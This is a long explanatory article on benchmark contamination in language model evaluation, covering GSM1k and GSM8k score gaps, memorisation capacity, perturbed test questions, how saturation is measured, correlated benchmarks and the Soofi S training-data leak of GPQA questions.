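| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 | +0.6 |

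Almost every size and version of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new questions. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models showed the same pattern less strongly. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored about the same on both tests. These results come from the latest version of the paper, in which the largest drop is 8 points. In the summary that Zhang and colleagues published on Scale AI's website, the largest drop is 13 points.

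Even models whose scores fell sharply could solve problems they had never seen. Phi-2's GSM8k score exaggerated its ability, but most of the score reflected real ability. The model answered half of the new questions correctly, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size.

The prompt affected some results as much as the questions did. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 76.0 per cent on GSM8k with the alternative prompt but 18.7 per cent with the standard one, probably because the marking program often failed to find its answers. It did 3 points better on the new questions with one prompt and 6 points worse with the other. A gap that appears with both prompts, as Math-Shepherd's does, is much stronger evidence.

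### How to read a gap

Some difference between two tests is likely even if nothing is wrong, because each test is only a sample of the possible questions. The standard error of the difference measures how large such chance differences usually are. For accuracies *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> on tests with *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> questions, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

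With 1,000 questions in each test and accuracy near 85 per cent, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is 1.6 percentage points. About 95 per cent of chance differences would be within 3.2 points, so a fall of 2 points could easily be due to chance, while one of 7 points needs another explanation.

Yi-34B-Chat is a borderline case. Its score fell by 3.5 points, or 1.88 standard errors. The results table gives a 3 per cent probability that chance would produce a fall at least this large, but the table's description refers to a change of this size in either direction, for which the probability is 6 per cent.

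Among 63 models, chance alone should make one or two scores fall by more than 1.96 standard errors. With the standard prompt, 17 fell by that much, while only two rose by that much. The results aren't independent, since the models all answered the same questions and some are variants of one another, but 17 large falls are still hard to attribute to luck.

A gap too large for chance might still mean that the new questions are harder. If so, scores should also fall for people and for models that have seen neither test. It also helps to compare models with similar GSM8k scores. Math-Shepherd's score fell by 7.2 points on the new questions, while that of Claude 3 Opus, which had scored slightly lower on GSM8k, rose by 2.2. The 9.4-point difference is about four times its standard error, and harder questions can't easily explain it. But if Math-Shepherd's GSM8k score was inflated, it was really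 the weaker model, and harder questions might have hurt it more.

The developer may also have chosen the model for its score on the old test. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 85 per cent, and releases the one that does best on a set of 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, the winner would average about 87 per cent on that set and 85 per cent on new questions, even though no question had leaked. Real versions of a model share many mistakes, so the effect would usually be smaller. A developer can tell selection from leakage by testing all 20 versions on both sets. Leaked questions in the shared training data would raise the average of all 20 on the old set, whereas selection inflates only the winner's score.

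Outsiders don't have the discarded versions, so Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of memory in the released ones. They calculated how probable each model found the text of the GSM8k test, using the average log-probability per character:

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is a token, *x*<sub><*i*</sub> is the text before it and *c* is the number of characters. Dividing by *c* allows comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently.

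Models that assigned the test a higher probability tended to have larger gaps. The abstract gives 0.36 as the squared rank correlation, but the main text gives it as the correlation itself. The reported p-value of 0.03 fits the main text's version better. That is the weaker relationship, with differences in one ranking accounting for only about 13 per cent of the differences in the other.

Several models didn't follow the trend. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but gave the test text a fairly low probability. Its developers trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and the GSM1k team suspect these grades passed on information about GSM8k's solutions. The Llemma models gave the text a high probability but had almost no gap. Their developers found a few GSM8k problems in the training data, but these apparently did little to raise their scores. Leakage therefore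 probably explains some of the gaps, while others may come from training on similar problems or choosing models by their GSM8k scores.

### Why a small gap proves little about a strong model

If a model would answer a question correctly anyway, memorising it adds nothing to its score. Suppose a model's accuracy on new questions is *a*, and it has also memorised a random share *m* of the old test. Memory then helps only on the questions it would have got wrong, so

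$$\text{gap} = m(1-a)$$

Phi-2 answered about 50 per cent of the new questions correctly and scored 6.3 points higher on the old ones, which implies that it had memorised about 13 per cent of the test. Math-Shepherd answered 75 per cent of the new questions correctly and scored 7.2 points higher on the old ones, which implies that it had memorised about 29 per cent. GPT-4o's gap was only 0.2 points, but sampling error means that the true gap could be as large as 2.2. Because GPT-4o got only 7 per cent of the new questions wrong, a gap that large would mean that it had memorised about 30 per cent of the old ones.

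This calculation is rough because models don't memorise questions at random. But it shows that the leading models' small gaps in 2024 are good evidence that these models could solve school arithmetic problems, and weak evidence that they hadn't seen the test.

The GSM1k team offered two explanations for these small gaps. Strong models may reason well enough not to need memorised answers, or their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully. The team favoured the first explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

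New questions in the old style also can't detect training that helps with the style as a whole. Training on near-copies of some murder mysteries raised scores on the others, so training on near-copies of GSM8k questions could have raised scores on GSM1k too. A model that scores equally well on GSM8k and GSM1k may therefore be good at short word problems and still struggle with other arithmetic.

### Dated, private and unsolved questions

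GSM1k was expensive to write, and only models trained before its release were certain not to have seen its questions. Some benchmarks add questions continually instead. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from competitions and records when each one appeared, so a model can be tested on problems published after its training data ended.

If a model does much better on older problems, it may have seen them, but the newer problems may also be harder. Comparing models whose training data ends at different dates can separate these explanations. Harder problems would lower every model's score from the same month onwards, whereas leakage would make each model's score drop on problems published after its own training data ends. A comparison by date also provided the evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500.

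Models can score highly on benchmarks that regularly add new questions. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found the five best models on LiveCodeBench within 3.9 points of one another, and the uncertainty they calculated implies scores of around 90 per cent. On LiveBench, the top five were within 1.1 points at about 79 per cent. An overall score may include older problems, so it is weaker evidence of generalisation than a score on only the problems released after a model's training.

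Competitions provide new problems too, but not many. An edition of AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. For a model with 90 per cent accuracy, the standard error of a single score is about 5.5 points.

Keeping questions private is another way to stop them leaking. The games in ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation scores models on games that it doesn't publish. People can solve all of them, but the best model at release scored about 0.5 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

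Astra can't have learned the solutions to these games from public web pages. But the 37-point gap between the two harnesses is far larger than any gap between GSM8k and GSM1k, so scores on old and new questions are comparable only if the harness is the same.

To test commercial models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send its private questions to the developers' servers. They thought the developers were unlikely to train on these questions, but kept a few finished ones out of the test in case they did. If a model later did worse on the reserved questions than on the ones in the test, that would suggest the test questions had entered its training data.

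Unsolved problems offer stronger protection against memorisation, because there is no published answer to copy. Epoch AI, a research organisation which also runs the FrontierMath benchmark, uses problems left open by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A correct proof is good evidence that a model can produce something new, though a problem listed as open sometimes turns out to have a forgotten solution in an old paper. Such results are harder to turn into a score. Some of the problems may be impossible with current mathematics, so solving two out of 50 is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed on problems that can be solved, and even weaker evidence of how well it would do routine work.

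### Do private benchmarks last longer?

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. They called a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models. If leaked questions were the main reason for high scores, private benchmarks should take longer to saturate.

They measured saturation by comparing the gap between the best model's score, *s*<sub>1</sub>, and the fifth best, *s*<sub>5</sub>, with the uncertainty in that gap:

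$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

The index *S* is near 1 when the top five scores are too close to tell apart, and near 0 when they are well separated. On MATH-500, the best score was 99.2 per cent and the fifth best was 98.2. The researchers put the standard error at 3.4 points, so *R* is about 0.30 and *S* is 0.92. They classed benchmarks with an index of at least 0.7 as highly saturated, and 29 of the 60 met that threshold.

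That standard error is much larger than the usual formula gives, because the researchers replaced the number of questions with its square root to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. MATH-500's 500 questions therefore count as about 22. With all 500, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index would fall from 0.92 to 0.14, which counts as low. When the researchers repeated the whole analysis with the full question counts, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18 per cent stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated.

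The result on privacy is weaker still, because 56 of the benchmarks were public and only four were private. If half of all private benchmarks were saturated, an estimate from a random sample of four would have a standard error of 25 percentage points. Private benchmarks could therefore last much longer than public ones without the difference showing up in a study of this size. The index also measures how close the top scores were at one moment, not how quickly they converged.

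Even if the result is right, it has several possible explanations. Models may have become good at the tasks, and would then do well whether or not they had seen the questions. Akhtar and colleagues suggest instead that developers who repeatedly aim at a fixed type of test get better at that type, even if the questions never leak. Private questions may also leak during testing, and a small test may fail to separate models that really differ.

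Comparing public and private benchmarks can't distinguish between these explanations, so other tests are needed. A fresh set of questions in the same style would reveal a leak, a related benchmark in another style would reveal narrow practice, and a longer version of the original would show whether it was too small.

The study's evidence about age is also less clear than its conclusions suggest. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 per cent were saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old, and the trend in the index was not statistically significant. In a joint analysis of many factors, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors. But the number of questions is part of the formula for the index, so having more questions reduces the standard error and lowers the index even if the models' scores stay the same.

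The researchers also found that benchmarks written by experts held up better, and named ARC-AGI as one that was still unsaturated. The first version of ARC-AGI has since become saturated, and the ARC Prize Foundation has verified scores of 98 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5. FrontierMath also became saturated quickly, although experts wrote it and most of its problems are unpublished. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the best score on its hardest tier rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the problems between those dates, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

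### One question, three kinds of change

Researchers can change an old question instead of writing a new one, and see whether the model adapts. The table shows three kinds of change to a simplified problem about the price of a phone call.

| Version | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A call from a phone booth costs 6p a minute for the first 10 minutes and 5p a minute after that. What does a 60-minute call cost? | 310p |
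| New names and numbers | A call from a ship costs 8p a minute for the first 5 minutes and 6p a minute after that. What does a 45-minute call cost? | 280p |
| New rule | The original question, with every number written in base nine, where 10 means nine and 60 means fifty-four | 340p in base nine |
| Old solution fails | A call from a phone booth costs 6p a minute for the first 10 minutes, and the price drops by 1p a minute after every 10 minutes. What does a 60-minute call cost? | 210p |

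A model that had stored only the answer would give 310p every time, while one that had stored the method (multiply each price by its minutes, then add) would also get the second version right. The same method works in base nine, but the model can't use ordinary arithmetic. The last version looks almost the same as the original but has six prices instead of two, so a model that applied the old method without accounting for the change would again give 310p.

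### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8k test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test. They set conditions to keep the questions sensible, such as requiring whole-number answers, and gave the tests to 25 models.

Scores varied between versions of the questions. Gemma2-9B's best score was more than 12 points above its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini's was about 15 points above. The researchers took this as a sign of fragile reasoning, since every version needs the same steps.

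Chance could produce differences of that size. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of getting each question right, its scores on tests of 100 questions have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of 50 such scores would typically be about 18 points above the worst. The scores would vary less if the model consistently found some questions easy and others hard, but a range of 12 or 15 points is not surprising. Such a range shows that a single test of 100 questions is imprecise, as it would also be for a model that reasoned well but made occasional slips.

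The comparison with the original questions is more informative. For 21 of the 25 models, accuracy on the originals was above the average for the new versions. If each model were equally likely to do better or worse on the originals, this would happen about one time in 2,000. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to have slightly easier numbers, most models would score higher on them.

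Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed the names and numbers separately. With new names only, the average score stayed close to the original, and with new numbers it fell further. The larger drop could mean that models had memorised calculations from the original questions, or that the new numbers were harder to work with. The researchers made the second explanation less likely by choosing numbers in a similar range to the originals and checking that the models could still do arithmetic with them. A stricter test would use smaller, easier numbers, because harder arithmetic couldn't then explain a drop in scores.

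The size of the fall depended on the model. It was negligible for GPT-4o, which is consistent with that model's GSM1k result. It was also negligible for Llama 3 8B, which had lost about 5 points on GSM1k with the standard prompt but only 1 with the alternative. A model can therefore have a small gap on one set of new questions and a larger one on another.

With templates, researchers can generate a new version for every test and never use it again. But Zhang and colleagues point out that templates cover only a tiny part of the possible problems, because every version has the same structure. A model that had learned the 100 structures would do well on every version. GSM1k's writers were free to invent new situations, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

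### Extra clauses

The Apple researchers also lengthened some questions. In one version of the phone problem, the price drops a second time after 25 minutes. In another, there is also a 25 per cent discount on bills over $10. Accuracy fell with each extra clause, and faster as the questions grew longer. They argued that this is evidence against the models reasoning formally, because the number of steps rises only steadily.

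In the phone problem, however, the number of steps rises unevenly. The original takes four operations, the version with a second price drop takes seven, and the version with the discount takes nine, including a comparison with $10. The researchers acknowledge that a clause doesn't always add exactly one step. A person's accuracy would also fall on longer questions, so this result is weak evidence for or against memorisation.

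Other questions contained a clause that made no difference to the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65 per cent for Phi-3-mini. Showing the models eight worked solutions to the same question without the extra clause helped some of the weaker models but not most of the others.

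These falls are much too large to be due to chance, and the kiwi answers do seem to come from a habit of using every number in a calculation. But a pupil might also wonder why the question mentions small kiwis, since school problems rarely include irrelevant facts. The model could have misjudged what the questioner intended, even if its arithmetic and understanding of the story are sound. Giving pupils the same questions would show how much of the fall this explains.

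### New rules

Changing the rules of a task tests whether a model can apply a skill outside the conditions in which it usually learned it. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes a task as a function *f<sub>w</sub>* that turns a question into an answer, where *w* stands for the assumptions about the world. Researchers keep *f* and the question the same and change only *w*. In the phone example, *f* calculates the bill and *w* is the number base.

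*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2, leading models of the time, on 11 tasks under both the usual rules and unfamiliar ones. All did substantially worse under the unfamiliar rules, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning, though in most cases they still did better than guessing. It concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures tied to the usual conditions.

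A model might also fail because it misunderstood the new rule, so the researchers added a simple question about the rule itself. For base nine, the question might be which number comes after 18 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the tasks, so misunderstanding can't explain most of the drop in its scores.

GPT-4's lower accuracy under new rules shows that its skill depends on practice, but it doesn't mean that the model was reciting answers. People fluent in ordinary arithmetic are also slower and make more mistakes in base nine, because they have practised only base-ten number facts. Accuracy would have to fall close to guessing to show that the model has no general method, and it mostly didn't.

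### When the old solution fails

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) makes two altered versions of difficult problems from the MATH benchmark. The simple version can still be solved by the original method. The hard version changes only a little of the wording, but it alters the problem so fundamentally that the original method no longer works. A model that has learned a shortcut for the original problem can therefore solve the simple version but will get the hard one wrong.

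This design addresses a weakness of the GSM-Symbolic templates, which reward a model for remembering the right method. It also reflects practical use, where a problem often resembles a familiar one but differs in an important detail. The drawback is that the hard versions need more advanced skills. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), a later study of altered mathematics problems, also notes that the hard versions are somewhat more complex to solve.

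A paper on another 2025 benchmark, which changes a key condition in simple reasoning problems, reports that models still tended to recite the familiar solution. So the weakness persisted beyond the models that Apple tested in 2024. But models have improved so much since then that none of these results reliably shows how often the leading models of late 2026 make such mistakes. Their near-perfect scores on FrontierMath make it unlikely that changing the numbers in a school problem would cause them many errors. Those scores are weaker evidence that they can handle misleading wording, because a research-level problem seldom looks like a familiar one with a single detail changed.

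### Is the altered question just harder?

In all of these experiments, a model may do worse because the new version is harder or less clear. The most obvious control is to test people on both versions. If their accuracy falls as much as the model's, the alteration probably made the questions harder. A model that had no chance to learn the originals also works as a control, provided it can solve a reasonable share of the questions.

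Wrong answers are also evidence of whether models are reusing an old solution. If they were doing so on the last version of the phone problem, many would answer 310p, whereas if the problem were merely harder, they would make various mistakes, such as adding the six prices wrongly or miscounting the minutes. A researcher can work out in advance what answer the old solution would give to each altered question, then count how often models give it.

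It also helps to write unfamiliar questions that are as hard as the altered ones. For example, one could ask about a taxi fare that falls in six stages, in wording that doesn't resemble the phone problem. A model that gets both the taxi question and the altered phone question wrong probably can't handle six prices. If it gets the taxi question right but still answers 310p for the phone call, the calculation wasn't too hard for it, and its familiarity with the original question caused the mistake.

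## When does widening a test help?

A wider test takes more capacity to memorise, but ordinary benchmarks are still far smaller than what a model can store. The answers to MMLU's 14,042 questions, at two bits each, take up 28,084 bits, or 3.5 kilobytes.

### How much can a model store?

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured capacity by training small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. A string of 100 coin flips carries 100 bits. If a trained model gives that string a probability of 2<sup>−20</sup>, someone who has the model needs only 20 bits to specify it, so the model must be storing the other 80. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits over the whole training set, and enlarged the set until the total stopped rising.

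Memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the network). Storing each parameter at twice the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. The largest model in the paper's table of capacities has 6.9 million parameters and held about 25 million bits, so applying the figure to models with billions of parameters is an extrapolation.

Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 when small models had to memorise random labels. Any of these figures leaves ample room for the whole of MMLU, which takes about 927,000 bits, including 64 bits to recognise each question. A model with eight billion parameters could hold that 31,000 times over at 3.6 bits per parameter, and 6,700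 times over at 0.78 bits.

Morris and colleagues give the example of a model of this size trained on about seven terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times what it could store at 3.6 bits per parameter. Such a model cannot have memorised most of its training data, but it may still have memorised every benchmark in that data.

Rule-generated tasks can have too many cases for a model to memorise. There are 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> twenty-digit numbers, so there are about 4 × 10<sup>39</sup> different pairs to multiply, and each product takes up to 133 bits.

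| What the model would store | Bits | Parameters needed at 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU's answers alone | 28,084 | 7,800 |
| MMLU's answers, with 64 bits to recognise each question | 927,000 | 257,000 |
| Every product of two twenty-digit numbers | 5 × 10<sup>41</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>41</sup> |

A model with a trillion parameters that stored nothing but products would have room for about 27 billion of them, and the chance that they included the product of a randomly chosen pair of numbers would be less than one in 10<sup>29</sup>. As with Shieber's table of conversations, there are too many possible questions for the model to rely on stored answers.

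### What has to be true of the test

Suppose a model has stored the answers to a share *s* of the test questions, and answers the rest with accuracy *g*. Its expected score is

$$\text{score} = s + (1-s)\,g$$

Widening a test is supposed to make *s* so small that the score nearly equals *g*. If there are *N* possible cases and the model has stored *M* of them, a random question is a stored one with probability *M*/*N*. For this to work, *N* must be far larger than *M*, and the test's makers must draw the questions independently of what the model has stored.

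Even then, *g* may come from a shortcut that works only on this test, so the questions must include cases where a shortcut and a general method give different answers. *g* also varies between kinds of question, so the results must show each kind separately. Finally, nobody should have used the test to choose between models, because the winner's score tends to be too high. A test that meets only four of these five conditions can still mislead.

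### Far more cases than a model can store

MMLU is small enough for the eight-billion-parameter model to memorise, and adding subjects would not change that. At 66 bits a question, the model could store over 400 million multiple-choice questions, far more than anyone will write.

To rule out memorisation, the number of cases that a lookup table would have to treat differently must exceed the model's capacity. This number can be much smaller than the number of possible questions. A test that asks only whether the product of two twenty-digit numbers is odd has as many possible questions as before, but a table with four entries covers them all, because the product is odd only when both numbers are. Tests built from templates have the same weakness. In GSM-Symbolic, for example, every question follows one of 100 structures.

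### Questions drawn independently of the training data

Suppose a benchmark's makers generate 1,000 of the twenty-digit multiplications at random and publish them with the answers, and a developer's web crawler collects the page. A model trained on it can then score 100 per cent by storing about 25 kilobytes, even though the range of possible questions has not changed. The formula *M*/*N* no longer applies, because the test cases are the same as the stored cases.

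The remedy is to generate the questions after training, which is easy for multiplication. When people write the questions, an outsider usually has to trust the developer that the test and the training data are independent. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that most models had no public figures on how much of the test material was in their training data, and that outsiders could not measure it without access to the data. Outsiders probably cannot work out the overlap from the finished model either. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern models train on too much text for anyone to tell reliably whether an average passage was part of it.

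Independence has limited benefit even when it holds. A developer can run the same question generator with different random numbers and train on the output. No test question has leaked, so *s* is close to zero, but the model has practised that type of question. This is how a model could score 86 per cent on unseen MuSR mysteries and do no better on another set of mysteries.

### Questions on which the methods disagree

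The multiplications could be turned into a multiple-choice test, with three random numbers of the right length as the wrong options. The questions would be new, and there would be far too many possible ones to store. But the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model could work out that digit, discard every option that ends differently, and guess if more than one is left.

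Each wrong option has a one in ten chance of ending in the right digit. If *j* of the three do, the model picks the correct answer with probability 1/(1 + *j*). Averaging over the possibilities gives

$$\frac{1-0.9^4}{4\times 0.1} \approx 0.86$$

The model would score 86 per cent without being able to multiply numbers of more than one digit. If the test's makers gave all four options the same last digit, the score would drop to 25 per cent, the same as guessing. Asking for the whole product and giving no credit for partly correct answers would be better still.

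This improvement can leave the subject, the format and the number of questions unchanged, so it doesn't widen the test in the usual sense. It also requires someone to have thought of the last-digit trick. A varied collection of tasks gives some protection against shortcuts that nobody has thought of, because a trick that works on one kind of task will probably fail on another. But that protection depends on luck, and it shows only in separate results for each kind of task.

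### Results by kind of question

In July 2026 a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open model with 31.6 billion parameters and the same architecture as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the two models did about equally well on 12 of the 13 long-text tasks in the RULER benchmark. On the remaining task, finding the most frequent words in a text, Soofi S scored around 3 per cent on texts longer than 32,000 tokens, while Nemotron scored 60 to 64 per cent.

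In an average over the 13 tasks, that collapse would appear as a difference of four or five points. A reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that Soofi S was slightly worse with long texts in general. The separate results also helped the developers find a likely cause. They had trained the model on plenty of long documents but not on artificial exercises in extracting things from them.

The disadvantage of breaking results down is that each part has fewer questions. MMLU averages about 246 questions per subject, so for a model with 80 per cent accuracy, the standard error in one subject is about 2.5 percentage points. Even if the model were equally good at all 57 subjects, its scores in two or three of them would probably be more than five points from its average. A surprising result in one subject is therefore only weak evidence by itself, but it is a reason to write more questions on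 that subject.

### A test that nobody used to choose the model

A bigger test reduces the luck involved in picking the highest-scoring of 20 equally good versions of a model. Going from 1,000 questions to 100,000 cuts the amount luck adds to the winner's score from about two points to about 0.2.

Adding questions of the same kinds doesn't solve the other problem with selection, which is that a developer may choose a change that helps on the benchmark and does harm elsewhere. Suppose a benchmark covers 60 per cent of what users do. A model trained on one data recipe gets 80 per cent right on everything. A model trained on another gets 84 per cent right on the tasks in the benchmark and 70 per cent on the rest. The second model scores four points higher on the benchmark, but it gets only 78.4 per cent right across everything users do, compared with 80 per cent for the first. With more questions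 of the same kinds, the developer would be more likely to choose the second model.

A test that covers more of what users do would reduce the damage. But developers who select on the score still have a reason to let anything the test leaves out get worse.

Mild selection on benchmark scores is part of normal development. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Soofi S, describes a last round of training on 300 billion tokens. The developers discarded the result because it brought no clear improvement on benchmarks. Choosing between two nearly equal versions can't have changed the scores much, but a developer who makes hundreds of such decisions gradually fits the model to the benchmarks, even without training on any of their questions.

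### How much do forty benchmarks add?

People often answer doubts about one benchmark by pointing to results on many. If a model leads on 40 benchmarks, it seems unlikely that the same flaw affects them all. This argument is weaker when the scores are closely related.

Let each of *k* benchmark scores vary between models with variance σ<sup>2</sup>, and let *r* be the average correlation between two benchmarks. The average of the *k* scores then has variance

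$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)r\bigr]$$

If the benchmarks were unrelated, *r* would be zero and the variance would fall to σ<sup>2</sup>/*k*, because their separate quirks would mostly cancel. Quirks that the benchmarks share don't cancel. One can therefore ask how many unrelated benchmarks would give an average with the same variance. Setting the expression above equal to σ<sup>2</sup>/*k*<sub>eff</sub> gives the effective number:

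$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

For 40 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.8, this is 40/32.2, or about 1.2.

| Benchmarks | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The effective number of benchmarks can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between them, however many one adds. Two unrelated benchmarks would therefore have a higher effective number than 400 benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8.

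Models' scores on different benchmarks tend to be highly correlated. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed the scores of dozens of open models on standard benchmarks. They found that a single weighted combination of scores, close to an overall average, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation between models, and three combinations together accounted for about 97 per cent. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI found a similar common factor among more recent models. The second factor, "Claudiness", separates Anthropic's Claude models from others, because they tended to be better at acting as agents and worse at mathematics and images than their overall level would suggest.

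These figures depend on which models are included. A sample ranging from tiny models to enormous ones will show high correlations, since the enormous ones are better at nearly everything. Among five leading models of similar strength, the correlations are likely to be much lower, and a second factor like Epoch AI's can determine which model comes out ahead.

### Why scores rise and fall together

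One explanation for the correlation is that the models differ in some general ability and every benchmark measures it. If all of the shared variation comes from that ability, the average of the 40 benchmarks measures it almost perfectly, since the standard formula for the reliability of an average gives 32/32.2, or 99.4 per cent. The effective number of 1.2 would then mean only that 39 of the benchmarks were unnecessary.

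The other explanation is that some developers train more than others on material that resembles the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that one family of models may seem superior to another merely because its developers did more of this. Such training would have to affect many benchmarks at once to produce a correlation, and some developers use training data that could do so. Soofi S was trained partly on QA-base, which consists of reworded practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. Droste and colleagues compare it to benchmark-derived material in the training data of Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3. If every developer used the same amount of such material, all the scores would rise without changing the differences between models, but unequal amounts would make some models look better on all 25 benchmarks together.

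Benchmarks can also share a fault in the way researchers run them. Droste and colleagues at first used a setting that cut off long solutions to competition problems before the model had reached an answer. Soofi S scored 9.8 per cent on one set of these problems, and 79.4 per cent once the fault was corrected. The fault lowered the strongest models' scores the most, and adding more benchmarks with the same setting would only have seemed to confirm that these models were bad at mathematics.

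The correlation alone can't show which explanation is right, and more than one may be. A general ability should show up on tests that appeared after training and look unlike the old ones, and it should remain when researchers give all the models the same practice. Recent models' success on unfamiliar games and open mathematical problems is hard to explain by practice on old benchmarks, so general ability must account for much of their progress. A lead of a few points for one model over another may still have a different cause.

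Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models with a composite index, changed the index in September partly to address this problem. It gave more weight to private test sets "to prevent gaming" and dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because scores had saturated. A later version combines only nine evaluations. If their average correlation were 0.3, they would have an effective number of 2.6, about twice that of 40 benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8.

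### Soofi S and the reworded GPQA questions

The Soofi S consortium had published its training data. Two months earlier, people outside the team had found that one part of it, QA-base, contained reworded questions from the GPQA test, including GPQA Diamond.

According to The Decoder, the mistake came from a label. The consortium meant to include only practice questions, which benchmarks usually publish separately under the label "train", so its software selected material by label. GPQA has no practice questions, but on Hugging Face, where developers share such data, all its test questions are labelled "train". An audit found the same mistake with three more benchmarks, none of which the team had used to evaluate the model.

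QA-base made up only about 0.05 per cent of the material for the second phase of training, in which developers concentrate their best data. Nobody noticed anything wrong at the time. Soofi S's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3 to 43.4 per cent during training, without a sudden jump, and its scores on other tests were rising too. Droste and colleagues at first credited the result mainly to the reasoning material in the second phase.

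The first version of their report compared models using a Capability Index, the average of five results (code, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, and the overall English and German averages), each divided by the best model's result. GPQA Diamond alone had a fifth of the weight, even though the two overall averages cover dozens of tests. The table shows how this weighting affected the comparison with Nemotron 3 Nano, with the code result taken as the average of the HumanEval and MBPP scores.

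| Part of the index | Soofi S | Nemotron 3 Nano | Best model | Lead as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 72.0 | 69.9 | 72.0 | 3.0% |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 86.5 | 86.5 | −0.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 33.8 | 50.0 | 19.2% |
| English average | 70.1 | 68.3 | 74.6 | 2.4% |
| German average | 79.1 | 74.9 | 81.6 | 5.1% |

The last column averages 5.9 per cent, and GPQA Diamond accounts for about two thirds of that lead. Without that test, the lead would be 2.5 per cent. But by the same calculation, GPQA Diamond accounts for a little over a third of the lead over Olmo 3 32B and a fifth of the lead over Ministral 3 14B, which was much weaker at code.

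These figures show how much of the lead came from GPQA Diamond, but not how much came from the leak. Some of the 9.6-point difference between the two models on that test may reflect real knowledge of science, and some may be luck, since the test has only 198 questions and the difference is about two standard errors. Separating the leak's effect from these would require training Soofi S again without the leaked questions.

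The consortium published a corrected report within two weeks of the release. It removed GPQA, recalculated every model's averages and reported that the ranking had not changed. Soofi S's lead over Olmo 3 32B in English fell from 2.8 points to 1.5, and its lead over Apertus 70B in German fell from 6.3 to 5.9. The team had also removed a separate group of tests from the averages, so GPQA doesn't account for the whole change. It now checks its training data for wording that overlaps with any of its test questions instead of relying on labels, though this can still miss reworded questions.

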